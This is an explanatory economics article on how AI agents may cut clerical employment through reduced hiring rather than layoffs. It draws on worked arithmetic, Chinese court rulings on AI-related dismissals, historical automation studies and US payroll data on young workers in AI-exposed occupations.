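# AI agents and jobs: reduced hiring versus layoffs, and how to measure the difference

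## Hires, departures and the ways a job can disappear

An employer that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to do office work needs fewer people for the same output. It can lay off staff, or it can let people leave on their own and hire fewer newcomers than it otherwise would have. Both can result in the same headcount, but only a layoff is an event with a date and a list of names, and most of what the public hears about AI and jobs concerns such events.

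*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review of the American evidence by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), found little sign that AI was causing significant job losses. It also reported human-resources executives' view that AI shows up more in merged roles and in hiring that firms avoid. Both can be true, but avoided hiring is hard to detect because an employer who decides not to fill a job looks much the same in the data as one who never needed to fill it.

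### The vocabulary

A job is a paid position with an employer, and a worker is the person who holds it. The distinction matters when counting losses. *The Flow Approach to Labor Markets* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2006) describes a business where two people quit and the employer replaces one of them. Two workers have left, one has arrived, and one job is gone, even though both people chose to leave.

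A hire is any addition to the payroll, and a separation is any end of a worker's job with an employer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* divides the separations in the US government's monthly employer survey into quits, "layoffs and discharges", and a remaining group of retirements, transfers to other sites, disability and deaths. "Layoffs and discharges" also includes people fired for cause and seasonal staff whose work has ended. From here on, a layoff means a separation that the employer starts for reasons other than the worker's conduct.

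Attrition is the shrinking of a workforce when people quit or retire and the employer does not replace them. A backfill is a hire that replaces someone who left. A hiring freeze is a decision to stop hiring temporarily, across the firm or for some kinds of job. An avoided hire is a backfill or an addition to a growing team that the firm would have made if not for AI.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics survey does not record avoided hires. It counts a job as open only if work is available, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. If a manager decides in March that an AI agent can cover for a clerk leaving in April, and so never recruits a replacement, the survey records the clerk's quit but no job opening.

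Clerical work is office work that processes information by set procedures, such as data entry, claims handling, bookkeeping, scheduling and routine customer service. The nearest official category, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' "office and administrative support occupations", is only a loose match. It includes bookkeeping clerks, bank tellers, receptionists and customer service representatives, but also postal workers and emergency dispatchers.

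An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of several steps, using other software, with little human direction. In an insurance office, it might open a claim, check the policy, write to the customer for a missing receipt, and then pay the claim or pass it to a person. An AI assistant helps a person who still does the task, for example by drafting that letter. Either could reduce the number of clerks an office needs. An assistant saves many people part of their day, so somebody has to rearrange the work before the time saved amounts to a whole job.

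### One equation and an invented office

Everything here rests on an identity that holds for any employer over any period:

headcount at the end = headcount at the start + hires − separations

It is bookkeeping, so it cannot be wrong, and it cannot explain anything either. What it does is fix the options. A firm that wants a lower figure on the left must raise separations or cut hires. (For a group defined by age there is one more term. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, add a remainder to the equation partly because people have birthdays: a clerk who turns 25 drops out of the 22–24 band without leaving her desk.)

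A hypothetical claims office employs 1,000 clerks, and 200 of them leave by choice each year. Because business is growing, the office would normally hire 250 people in a year, 200 to replace those who left and 50 to handle extra claims, and finish with 1,050 clerks. Now it installs an agent that does the work of 100 clerks, so it needs only 950.

It could lay off 100 people and hire 250 as planned. Or it could lay off nobody and hire 150. The arithmetic comes out the same:

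| Invented claims office | Hires | Leave by choice | Layoffs | Clerks at year's end | Recorded change | Gap from the no-agent year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 250 | 200 | 0 | 1,050 | +50 | none |
| Agent does the work of 100, firm lays off | 250 | 200 | 100 | 950 | −50 | −100 |
| Agent does the work of 100, firm hires less | 150 | 200 | 0 | 950 | −50 | −100 |
| Agent does the work of 50, firm hires less | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | −50 |

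An employer may lay off 100 clerks while recruiting 250 people for other sites or other skills. Davis and colleagues found that 16 percent of US hires took place at establishments whose headcount fell that month.

In both versions of the 100-clerk case, the office's recorded headcount falls by 50. The agent's effect is twice that, because without it the office would have grown to 1,050. That figure is the counterfactual, meaning what headcount would have been without AI, and no payroll file contains it. One can assume a figure in an invented example, but somebody has to estimate it for a real firm. A later section covers the methods.

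In the last row of the table, an agent does the work of 50 clerks, which removes the 50 posts that growth would have added. The office still replaces everyone who leaves, so it loses no posts through attrition and headcount stays at 1,000. Hiring falls by 20 percent, from 250 to 200, but no statistic records a job loss.

That holds even for the statistics designed to catch lost jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions* describes a quarterly census, built from unemployment insurance records, that adds up job losses at every private establishment that closes or contracts. An establishment whose headcount does not fall contributes no losses, regardless of changes within it. Over the invented office's year, this rule gives 50 lost jobs in either version of the 100-clerk case and none in the 50-clerk case. The smaller agent would show up in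 that census only as the absence of 50 job gains.

### Why hiring moves before headcount

Headcount builds up over many years of hiring, so a small percentage change in headcount can mean a large percentage change in hiring. In the 50-clerk case, the missing posts equal 4.8 percent of the 1,050 clerks the office would have had and 20 percent of those it would have hired.

The difference is larger early on. Suppose the office spreads its hiring evenly over the year and cuts it by a fifth from January. In the first month it hires about 17 people instead of 21, which is already the full 20 percent drop. Headcount at the end of January is only about four lower than it would have been, or 0.4 percent, which is well within the normal variation for an office that size.

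The order reverses later. Suppose the agent never improves, a fifth of the clerks leave each year, and the business again needs 50 more of them in the second year. With the agent, the office starts at 1,000, loses 200 and hires 250. Without it, the office would have started at 1,050, lost 210 and hired 260. The shortfall in hiring shrinks from 50 to 10 while the gap in headcount stays at 50, so an analyst who looked only at second-year hiring would conclude that not much had happened. Hiring mostly recovers after one round of automation. If it stays down year after year at a real firm, either the automation is continuing or something else is the cause.

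A drop in hiring can be an early sign that AI is affecting jobs, but it often has other causes, such as higher interest rates or fewer orders.

A small change in hiring can have a large effect on net job growth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), American employers made 63.0 million hires in 2025 and recorded 62.8 million separations (38.0 million quits, 21.2 million layoffs and discharges, and 3.5 million others), so employment grew by about 0.2 million jobs. If employers had hired 1 percent fewer people and separations had not changed, there would have been 630,000 fewer jobs, about three times the year's net growth. Anyone looking for AI layoffs also has to find them among the 21.2 million layoffs and discharges, of which 100,000 would be less than half a percent.

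### How fast attrition can go

A firm that relies on departures has to wait for them. If it stops hiring altogether and a constant share s of its remaining staff leaves each year, headcount decays exponentially: after t years a fraction e^(−st) of the original staff is left. To shed a share x, the firm needs that fraction to fall to 1 − x. Solving for the time gives

T = −ln(1 − x) / s

Cutting headcount by 30 percent through attrition alone takes −ln(0.7)/s years, or about 0.357/s, where s is the yearly separation rate. If the firm replaces no one, that is about 1.4 years at a rate of 0.25 and 3.6 years at 0.10. If it replaces some leavers, only the separations it leaves unfilled count, so a firm with a rate of 0.25 that replaces half its leavers needs nearly three years.

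The quit rate is a safer guide to a realistic s than the total separations rate, which includes the layoffs a firm on this route wants to avoid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 22. Annual average quits rates by industry and region* gives 1.3 percent a month for finance and insurance, or roughly 16 percent a year. At that pace a 30 percent cut takes about 2.3 years, though retirements would shorten the wait somewhat. The bureau's *Table 20. Annual average total separations rates by industry and region* gives 2.1 percent a month for finance and insurance in 2025, or about 25 percent a year, and 1.5 percent a month for government, or about 18 percent a year. These are industry averages across all staff, and clerks may leave faster or slower than their managers.

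The departure rate, s, also changes over time. Across the whole economy, the monthly quit rate fell from 2.8 percent in 2022 to 2.0 percent in 2025. If the average employer replaced no one who quit, and no one left for other reasons, cutting its staff by 30 percent would have taken about 13 months at the 2022 rate and about 18 months at the 2025 rate. Many people quit because they have found another job, so when many employers cut hiring at the same time, fewer of their staff leave and each employer takes longer to shrink this way.

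An occupation loses workers more slowly than a single firm does, because a clerk who moves from one insurer to another leaves the first firm but not clerical work. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support jobs to fall by 4.0 percent, or 752,100, between 2025 and 2035, partly because of AI tools. That implies about 18.8 million such jobs in 2025. The Bureau also expects about 1.7 million openings a year in these occupations, because so many workers leave them permanently. Its *Occupational openings* page defines openings as separations from the occupation plus the net change in employment. By this rough calculation, permanent departures are a little under 1.8 million a year, or between 9 and 10 percent of the workforce in these occupations.

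The projected decline is about 75,000 clerical jobs a year, which employers as a whole could achieve without layoffs by not replacing roughly one in 24 of the clerks who leave the occupation. However, the firms and towns that lose the jobs may not be the ones where people are leaving. Cutting 30 percent of all clerical jobs through attrition alone would take nearly four years, even if no employer hired anyone new to the occupation. If agents improve faster than that, the rest of the cut would have to come from layoffs or from clerks moving into other kinds of work.

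The same limit applies to the invented office. It planned 250 hires, so in one year it can adopt an agent that does the work of 250 clerks without laying anyone off. If the agent does the work of 300, the office needs 750 people, but a complete hiring freeze only brings it down to 800. It must then lay off 50 people or keep them on into the next year. The formula also leaves out that the people who leave are seldom the people whose work the agent does, so a firm that shrinks by attrition has to keep moving those who stay into the jobs left empty.

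Davis and colleagues noted that an employer can cut its workforce substantially over several months by hiring less and relying on attrition, and that industries with low attrition, such as manufacturing, see bigger layoffs when demand falls. But they found that most American job destruction was too abrupt to have happened this way. In the third quarter of 2001, 68 percent of it took place at establishments that shrank by a tenth or more within the quarter. By comparison, finance and insurance, at its 2025 rate, loses about 6 percent of its staff in a quarter from all causes. The 2001 figure comes from a recession, though the economists found similarly abrupt cuts in good times, and it covers every kind of shock, from lost customers to closures. A firm phasing in software may well have more time to shrink through attrition.

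### Who bears the cost

Layoffs harm incumbents, the people who already have the jobs. In the invented office, 100 clerks lose their pay, and Davis and colleagues point out that unemployment is both more common and longer after a layoff than after a quit. Reduced hiring harms the 100 applicants who would otherwise have received an offer. They get no notice or severance, and they can't know that they are among the 100. Some of them will find other work within weeks, so 100 avoided hires do not mean 100 people unemployed, and neither do 100 layoffs. The harm grows if many offices do the same in the same year, because there are then fewer other jobs to find.

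Meng and Chen describe a trade-off between insiders and outsiders, in which restricting recruitment can protect current employees but harm job seekers. They add that entry jobs provide training and a path to promotion as well as a wage, so an applicant who misses out on one may lose more than the first year's pay.

A fall in the number of clerks aged 22 to 25 can result from either reduced hiring or layoffs. Where employers lay off by seniority, the most recent recruits go first, and they are mostly young. Telling the two causes apart requires separate counts of hires and separations for that age group.

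AI agents can also reduce work for people who are neither applicants nor staff. Official statistics count agency workers and outside contractors under their employer of record rather than the office where they work. If the claims office ends a contract for 40 temporary clerks because the agent now does their work, its own payroll shows no separations, layoffs or change in headcount. Any separation that follows will appear under the staffing agency, in a different industry.

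## Why firms cut hiring before staff, and what past automation shows

A firm can usually end a staffing agency's contract at little cost, but dismissing its own clerks costs more. The cost of dismissal largely explains why a firm with a new AI agent might stop hiring but keep its staff.

### What a dismissal costs

Severance is the easiest layoff cost to calculate. Under China's Labor Contract Law, which China Justice Observer publishes in English, an employer owes one month's salary for each year a worker has served, with a cap for high earners. The invented claims office has 1,000 clerks, 200 departures a year and, because business is growing, 250 vacancies a year. On 1 January, it starts using an AI agent that does the work of 100 clerks. Laying off 100 clerks with an average of five years' service would cost 500 months' salary under the Chinese rule.

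Keeping the surplus clerks also costs money, because the office must pay them until it has other jobs for them. But it has about 21 vacancies a month. If it stops recruiting and moves the surplus clerks into those vacancies, it places the last of them in just under five months, and the average clerk waits 2.4 months. Even if they do no work while they wait, the office spends 240 months' pay on them, less than half the cost of severance.

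That result depends entirely on moving surplus clerks into vacant jobs. Suppose the 100 do data entry, and the vacancies are for assessors, a job the office cannot easily train them to do. The surplus then shrinks only when one of those 100 leaves. If a fifth of those remaining leave each year, the average clerk stays another five years, and the office pays 60 months' salary per clerk to avoid five months of severance. Few firms would do that. The case for attrition therefore depends more on how easily clerks can move to other jobs in the office than on the size of their severance.

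The cost of losing employees' knowledge is harder to estimate. A clerk who has handled claims for years knows which brokers send incomplete forms and which customers have already complained, and little of this is in the manual. Automation can make such people more useful. When AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, replaced switchboard operators with dial equipment between the world wars, the calls that still needed a person were the more difficult ones, such as long-distance and emergency calls. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) report in *Answering the Call of Automation* that this work required better-trained and more experienced operators. Employers lose this knowledge through attrition too, and they do not choose who quits. In a layoff, they can choose who leaves, where law and union agreements allow it.

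Morale is another reason to cut hiring before staff. The clerks who know a procedure must explain it to whoever sets up the agent and report the agent's mistakes. If they expect to lose their jobs once it works, they have good reason to be unhelpful or to look for other work, and those who can find it most easily will leave first. Employers have long acted on this worry. *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960), a Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin on 20 American offices that installed large computers, found that most of the offices gave staff advance notice, promised them job security and cut back on filling vacancies.

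### The value of waiting

In January the office does not know whether the agent will still be doing the work of 100 clerks in June. It might make expensive errors or handle only simple claims. A layoff is hard to undo, but the office can end a hiring freeze by recruiting again.

One can put this in a formula. Measure everything in months of pay per clerk. Let S be severance, R the cost of recruiting and training a replacement, m the length of a trial, and q the probability that the agent fails. The office can make two mistakes. If it lays clerks off at once and the agent fails, it has wasted S + R. If it waits and the agent works, it has wasted m, the pay of people it did not need during the trial. Laying off at once is the cheaper bet only if

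q(S + R) < (1 − q)m, that is, if q < m / (m + S + R)

Suppose, with invented figures, that severance is five months' pay, replacing a clerk costs four months' pay, and the trial lasts three months. The threshold is then 3/12, so the office should wait if it thinks the agent has more than a one-in-four chance of failing. The formula assumes that a month of missing work costs the office exactly a month's pay. If late claims bring fines, the threshold is lower. A hiring freeze lowers it further, because some surplus clerks fill vacancies during the trial.

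The same reasoning can stop hiring before any agent can do the job. An employer who expects better agents soon may leave a post empty and ask the team to cover the work, because a clerk hired today may be surplus in a year and would then cost severance. Some avoided hires may therefore reflect a forecast about AI rather than automation. If the forecast proves wrong, employers resume that hiring.

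Hiring freezes also do harm, but it comes later and falls mostly outside the firm. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which novices pick up skills that nobody can write down by working beside experts. Novices cannot borrow against the earnings those skills will bring, and wages cannot fall below zero, so they can offer only their labour in exchange for training. Once machines do the novices' tasks, that labour is worth less, and the best experts take on fewer novices than would be good for the economy. Output rises at first and can then grow more slowly. This can happen even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same, because some novices end up with weaker mentors. The effect reverses if automation frees enough of the experts' time to supervise more novices. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits the more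 pessimistic case better, but notes that direct evidence on where the affected juniors end up is scarce.

A hiring freeze costs a single firm more than it appears to. Ide also cites a model by Friebel and colleagues in which AI changes how many juniors each senior needs, and firms respond by freezing hiring and later increasing it.

### When firms lay people off anyway

Each step of this argument can fail, most obviously the reliance on staff turnover. By the attrition formula in the previous section, an office that loses 20% of its clerks a year can cut their number by 10% in a little over six months. If only 5% leave each year, the same cut takes just over two years, and the office pays surplus staff in the meantime.

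A sudden jump in what the technology can do has the same effect, because it can leave the office with more surplus clerks than a year's vacancies can absorb. Agents may be more prone to such jumps than older machines, because a firm can switch on a new version of software it already has, whereas the offices Weinberg studied waited an average of 15 months for the computer to arrive.

Pressure to cut costs has the same effect. A firm that is losing customers has fewer vacancies to move staff into, and it may need to cut costs faster than attrition allows. Layoffs are expensive up front, but under the five-month severance rule they pay for themselves within five months. A profitable insurer and a failing one could therefore buy the same agent and treat their clerks quite differently. It would be hard to tell how many of the failing firm's layoffs AI caused, since the firm might well have made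 them anyway.

### Growth in demand

If the business grows quickly enough, the office may need neither layoffs nor a hiring freeze. But if that growth would have happened without the agent, it only hides the agent's effect on jobs, as in the 50-clerk case in the previous section.

When an AI agent reduces the labour a firm needs, growth in the firm's output cancels that effect only if the agent caused the growth. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) separates three channels: AI lets a firm produce its existing output with less labour, it can lead the firm to produce more, and it changes which tasks belong to which jobs. The change in employment is the net result of all three.

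Suppose clerks' pay is 30 percent of the cost of an insurance policy, and an AI agent cuts clerical work per policy by 10 percent. Costs then fall by 3 percent, but the insurer must sell about 11 percent more policies (1/0.9 = 1.11) to keep all its clerks busy. If it passes the whole saving on to customers, sales must rise by about 3.7 percent for every 1 percent off the price. Demand for insurance probably won't rise that much, and cheaper claims handling doesn't increase the number of car accidents. Such a large increase is more plausible where customers have long wanted more than they could afford, as may be true of software.

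Cheaper clerical work can also create demand inside the firm. Eight of the offices Weinberg studied reported 18 kinds of information they had not produced before the computer, including a weekly report on how efficiently each factory job was running. Some of this added to the clerks' workload.

### When every office freezes at once

Attrition slows when other employers stop hiring too. Suppose that of the 200 clerks who leave the invented office each year, 80 retire or leave office work and 120 take jobs at other offices.

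If every office hires h people a year instead of the usual 250, and moves between offices rise and fall in proportion to hiring, each office loses 80 + 120 × (h/250) clerks and ends the year with 920 + 0.52h. To get down to 950 clerks, each office must cut its hiring to about 58. An office acting alone would only have to cut to 150.

| Invented claims office | Only this office cuts hiring | Every office cuts hiring |
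|---|---|---|
| Hires that bring headcount to 950 | 150 | 58 |
| Headcount after a year with no hiring | 800 | 920 |
| Largest agent it can absorb in a year without layoffs | work of 250 clerks | work of 130 clerks |

A general freeze is thus much harder on applicants than a freeze at one firm, and it reduces each employer's headcount less. It also keeps dissatisfied clerks in jobs they would otherwise have left. Economists call a labour market with few hires and few separations "low-hire, low-fire". People with jobs are fairly safe in such a market, but newcomers struggle to find work. A rise in interest rates that makes employers cautious sets off the same loop without AI. But if an agent spread through a whole industry in one year, employers would quickly reach the limit in the right-hand column, and layoffs would follow sooner than the single-firm calculation suggests.

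### The Hangzhou rulings

Courts can change how much it costs to dismiss a worker, as Chinese courts did in 2026 for dismissals that employers blamed on AI. The best-known case comes from Hangzhou. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), a man surnamed Zhou joined a technology company there in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor on 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. He checked the output of large language models and filtered out illegal content. Models later took over the checking. The company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month, and when he refused, it ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan.

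Zhou thought the sum was too low and went to arbitration. The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful and supported his claim for more money. The company sued, lost in the district court, and appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which upheld the decision and published the case on 28 April 2026. Wang (2026), in *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal*, puts the award at over 260,000 yuan, which is more than ten months of his old salary.

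The case depended on Article 40 of the Labor Contract Law, which lets an employer dismiss someone, with 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, if the conditions on which the contract was based have greatly changed, the contract can no longer be performed, and talks about amending it have failed. The court held that replacing Zhou with AI was not such a change, which typically means an event like a relocation or merger. It also found that the company had not shown that the contract could no longer be performed, and that other work at a 40 percent pay cut was not a reasonable offer. *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) quotes a separate statement about the case, in which the court said that companies cannot unilaterally lay off staff or cut pay because of technological progress.

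In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau publicised an arbitration case about a map data collector whose employer had replaced him with AI. The panel reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt the technology to stay competitive and could not pass the risk to its staff. In June 2026 a Guangzhou court published a similar ruling in the case of a graphic designer surnamed Wei. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that his employer had paid him 41,000 yuan in severance and that the court ordered the employer to pay another 35,000. The judge wrote that "employers cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees", and added that companies should offer other posts or training first.

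These rulings are narrower than the headlines suggested, because they concern individual dismissals. Article 41 of the same law, which covers cuts of more than 20 people or more than a tenth of the staff, allows Chinese firms to cut jobs for reasons that include "a major technological updating". The employer must first try changing the contracts, explain the cuts to the union or the staff 30 days ahead, ask for their opinions and file its plan with the labour authorities. If it recruits again within six months, it must notify the people it laid off and give them preference on equal terms. An employer can also let a fixed-term contract run out, though it normally still owes severance.

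Firms avoid all of this by not hiring, because an applicant who never gets an offer has no contract and no claim to bring to arbitration. In the formula above, the rulings raise S, the cost of a layoff, but don't change the cost of leaving a post unfilled. A Chinese commentary by 斯凯有话说 (2026), *观察｜AI时代，不敢裁员也不愿招聘* ("afraid to lay off, unwilling to hire"), describes firms responding as one would expect. When someone leaves, the manager has the team cover the work with AI for three months, and if nothing goes wrong, the post disappears. It quotes a human-resources manager at an internet company whose department had left three posts unfilled in 2026.

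This opinion piece, which cites one unnamed manager, is thin evidence that the courts caused the freeze. The writer also dates the cuts in contractors and graduate recruitment from March 2026, a month before the Hangzhou court published its case, and China's economy was weak enough to explain much of the reluctance to hire. Michigan Public reported that nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 could not find a job in June. Eli Friedman, a labour scholar at Cornell University, told its reporter that the Chinese state has neither the capacity nor much interest in enforcing its labour laws rigorously. If he is right, some firms will dismiss people anyway and accept the legal risk. Even so, the incentive to cut hiring instead is clear. The legal protection is also limited for workers who win, as Zhou did. According to the commentary, he had still not found suitable new work more than a year after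 his dismissal.

### Office computers in the 1950s

The office computers in Weinberg's bulletin are the nearest historical match to an AI agent in a claims office. By mid-1957 the 20 offices he studied had each run a large computer for at least a year, and they made up more than half of the companies then using such machines for large-scale clerical work. Seven were in insurance. Each machine cost over $1 million to buy, and the offices used them for payrolls, billing and similar routine work. The Bureau's staff interviewed managers and union officials and examined personnel records.

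About 2,800 people worked in the units whose work the computer took over. A year after installation those units were about 25 percent smaller. Employers had laid off nine people. Close to a sixth of the staff had quit, retired, died or gone on leave, and about a third had moved to other positions, in the same unit or elsewhere in the office.

Those figures imply that roughly 700 posts had gone while fewer than 470 people had left voluntarily or died, so a couple of hundred others must have moved to units that had not been automated. There they presumably filled jobs the office would otherwise have hired for. If so, much of the avoided hiring took place in those units, and a researcher who looked only at the automated ones would have missed it.

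The slow pace of the change helped firms avoid layoffs. It took nearly three years on average to go from the first feasibility study to normal operation. Weinberg also credits job-security policies, a growing clerical workload and high turnover in a prosperous period, which are conditions under which the theory predicts few layoffs.

The bulletin also reports that total employment at 17 of the offices rose by an average of 7 percent between December 1953 and December 1957, compared with 15 percent for clerical workers nationally. Most of this eight-point gap must have causes other than computers, such as differences between these very large companies and the average employer. The units directly affected held about 5 percent of office staff, so a one-quarter cut in those units would lower total office employment by only 1.25 percent.

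The sample is biased towards favourable outcomes. The offices were large, many were in fast-growing industries, and Weinberg observed only the first year or so of a technology that they planned to extend. No one interviewed the typists and bookkeepers who might have been hired there in 1956 but were not.

### The telephone operators

Feigenbaum and Gross studied both people who lost jobs and people who did not get them. Around 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women, and AT&T was the country's largest employer. Its operating companies switched cities to dial telephones one at a time. Similar places made the change at quite different times, for reasons that had little to do with jobs. Lawrence, Massachusetts, for example, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939.

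The economists dated these changes from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They then used the 1910 to 1940 censuses to compare employment across more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial by 1940. This difference-in-differences design compares the change in employment in cities that switched with the change over the same years in cities that had not.

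After a city switched to automatic dialing, the number of young women working as telephone operators fell at once by 50 to 80 percent. That removed nearly 2 percent of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in those cities (AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940). Because up to 40 percent of operators left each year, many women would have held each job over time. Economists estimate that the loss may have closed off an entry-level job for 10 to 15 percent of the women in the most affected birth cohorts.

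Yet those later cohorts were as likely to have jobs as earlier ones. Some became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid work in restaurants. The economists found no sign that young women's wages fell much. They think employers in other industries found new uses for workers who had become easy to hire, since much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in cities where demand was weak during the Depression.

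The operators who already had the job fared worse. Feigenbaum and Gross linked some 27,000 operators to the next census, using family trees on a genealogy website to follow women who changed their names on marriage. They compared each with neighbours of similar age and background who also worked. Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those whose city had not, a drop of about a third. Operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women who kept working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

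AT&T's switch to dial equipment does not fit well with a simple version of the theory that firms cut hiring before staff. Turnover among operators was very high and preparation for each change took two or three years, yet incumbents still bore more of the harm. This was partly because crews cut the wires from the old switchboards in a few minutes, and every call needed an operator until then. The company could not reduce its staff in advance without harming the service. AT&T had also expected dial equipment to remove up to 80 percent of operators in large cities. Even if 40 percent of the remaining operators left every year and the company replaced none of them, a cut of that size would take four years.

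An agent that takes over one type of claim after another is closer to the computers Weinberg described, which offices applied piece by piece, while one that replaces a whole call centre on a fixed date is closer to the dial telephone.

Later cohorts of young women who could not become telephone operators did well because they turned to other office work. That may not happen with AI, since agents that do many kinds of clerical work at once could take over those jobs too. But clerks may have more time than the software's abilities would suggest, because AT&T was slow to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, date the invention of mechanical switching to the 1880s and attribute the long delay to the operators' central role, as call switching was tied to nearly everything else the company did. Clerks' work is often tied to the rest of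 a firm in a similar way.

### Routine jobs since the 1980s

Employers can also shrink a whole class of jobs mainly by hiring less. Cortes, Jaimovich, Nekarda and colleagues (2020), in *The Dynamics of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, examined the long decline of American jobs that follow set procedures, including factory and clerical work. They linked people's answers from one month to the next in the government's household survey to calculate how often people moved into and out of these jobs.

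Most of the decline in routine jobs came from a few changes in the rates at which people moved into and out of them. Unemployed people and people outside the labour force became less likely to move into routine jobs, and people in routine jobs became more likely to leave the labour force. Changes in young people's behaviour mattered most. The pattern fits adjustment through hiring, although part of the change came from more people leaving. Because the study tracked workers' moves and not the use of machines, its results do not show how much of the decline came from computers and how much from other causes, such as imports. They do show that reduced entry can shrink a large occupational group over decades.

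### German robots and Dutch automation

Two European studies seem to contradict each other. One found that automation displaced incumbent workers in the Netherlands, while the other found that robots in Germany shifted the burden onto young people entering the labour market. Raymond and Dillon contrast the two when discussing their own results on programmers.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and colleagues, uses German administrative records to compare workers and regions that were more and less exposed to industrial robots, judging exposure by the industries in each place. Robots reduced manufacturing employment, but new service jobs offset the loss. People who already worked in exposed industries were more likely than others to stay with their employer, often in different tasks. Factories hired fewer young workers, and more young people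 chose university over vocational training.

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos, Salomons and colleagues, 2025) covers Dutch private firms outside finance from 2000 to 2016. It compares staff at firms whose spending on automation had just jumped with staff at firms whose spending jumped later. Workers already at the automating firms became more likely to leave and then spent more time out of work. Over five years they lost roughly a tenth of one year's earnings, and older and longer-serving staff bore more of the loss.

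The findings conflict partly because the studies were designed differently. The Dutch researchers studied people already on the payroll, so their estimates of lost earnings could not include school-leavers the firms never hired. They also focused on years of unusually heavy spending, when a firm is most likely to have more surplus staff than vacancies. The German researchers measured the gradual spread of one type of machine through whole industries, which gives employers more time to reduce staff through retirements and by hiring fewer people.

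Institutions probably account for some of the rest. German manufacturers recruit many young people through apprenticeships, so they have a regular intake to reduce, and works councils and unions can press them to retrain existing staff. Strict dismissal law alone is a poor explanation, because Dutch law also makes dismissal hard. The Dutch losses were small and gradual compared with those after mass layoffs, so the two countries differ less than the contrast between "incumbents" and "entrants" suggests.

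## US payroll records on young workers in exposed occupations

To see whether American employers are responding to AI by hiring less rather than laying workers off, researchers need to count hires and separations by age and occupation. The government's monthly household survey is too small for this. In a typical month it reaches only 30 to 63 customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 nationwide, so estimates for that group often jump by a fifth from one month to the next.

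ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, serves firms with over 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow a sample of those workers up to June 2026. They report that employment of 22 to 25 year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in other occupations. They find no comparable gap for experienced workers, and they trace the shortfall to reduced hiring. They describe the gap but do not estimate how much of it AI caused.

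### What the payroll files contain

The main sample covers full-time employees under 70 at firms with ADP records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, or between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. ADP sorts their jobs into more than 7,000 standard titles, which its researchers match to the government's occupation codes. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) counted 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month.

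The sample keeps the same firms throughout, so ADP's gains and losses of clients do not look like hiring and firing. However, this excludes any firm that closed. If a call-centre contractor lost its clients to AI agents and shut down, its staff would be missing from the main figures. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1 percent in the official payroll statistics. Few of the firms have under ten employees, and exposed occupations make up a larger share of the sample than of the economy. The patterns by age and exposure were similar when firms could enter and leave the sample.

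### How an occupation gets an exposure score

The study compares occupations by AI exposure because ADP's files do not record whether a firm uses AI. An occupation's exposure score measures how much of its work AI could do, or how much of that work people already use AI for.

The main exposure score comes from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues, which uses O*NET, a database of the tasks in each American occupation. OpenAI's model GPT-4 rated whether a language model, or software built on one, could substantially cut the time each task takes, and the researchers validated the ratings against human judgments. An occupation's score combines the ratings of its tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by this score and divided them into fifths.

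The top fifth of occupations by exposure score includes most clerical jobs, such as customer service representatives, receptionists, office clerks, bookkeepers, bank tellers, billing clerks and insurance claims clerks, along with software developers and accountants. The bottom fifth includes warehouse labourers, cleaners, home health aides and plumbers. But the largest occupation in the top fifth, by number of ADP employees, is chief executives, so a high score is not a forecast that a job will disappear. In *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed such scores and objected that they measure whether automating a task is feasible but ignore the economic, legal and social factors that decide how fast employers do it.

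The scores also stay fixed while jobs change. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, rated the tasks listed in 9.4 million American job postings. The average posting became less exposed to AI during 2023. From the third quarter of that year, about 52 percent of the decline came from employers advertising different jobs and 39 percent from employers changing the tasks within similar jobs. For example, if an office adjusts to AI by no longer asking its receptionists to type letters, but still hires receptionists, a fixed score for that occupation would not reflect the change.

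The study's other measure uses the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts millions of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by the O*NET task they relate to. Claude then labels the type of use as automating, complementary, or neither. In automating use, a person hands over a whole task with little further involvement, or keeps reporting errors until the model has fixed them. In complementary use, the person works on a draft with the model, asks it to explain something, or has it check their own work.

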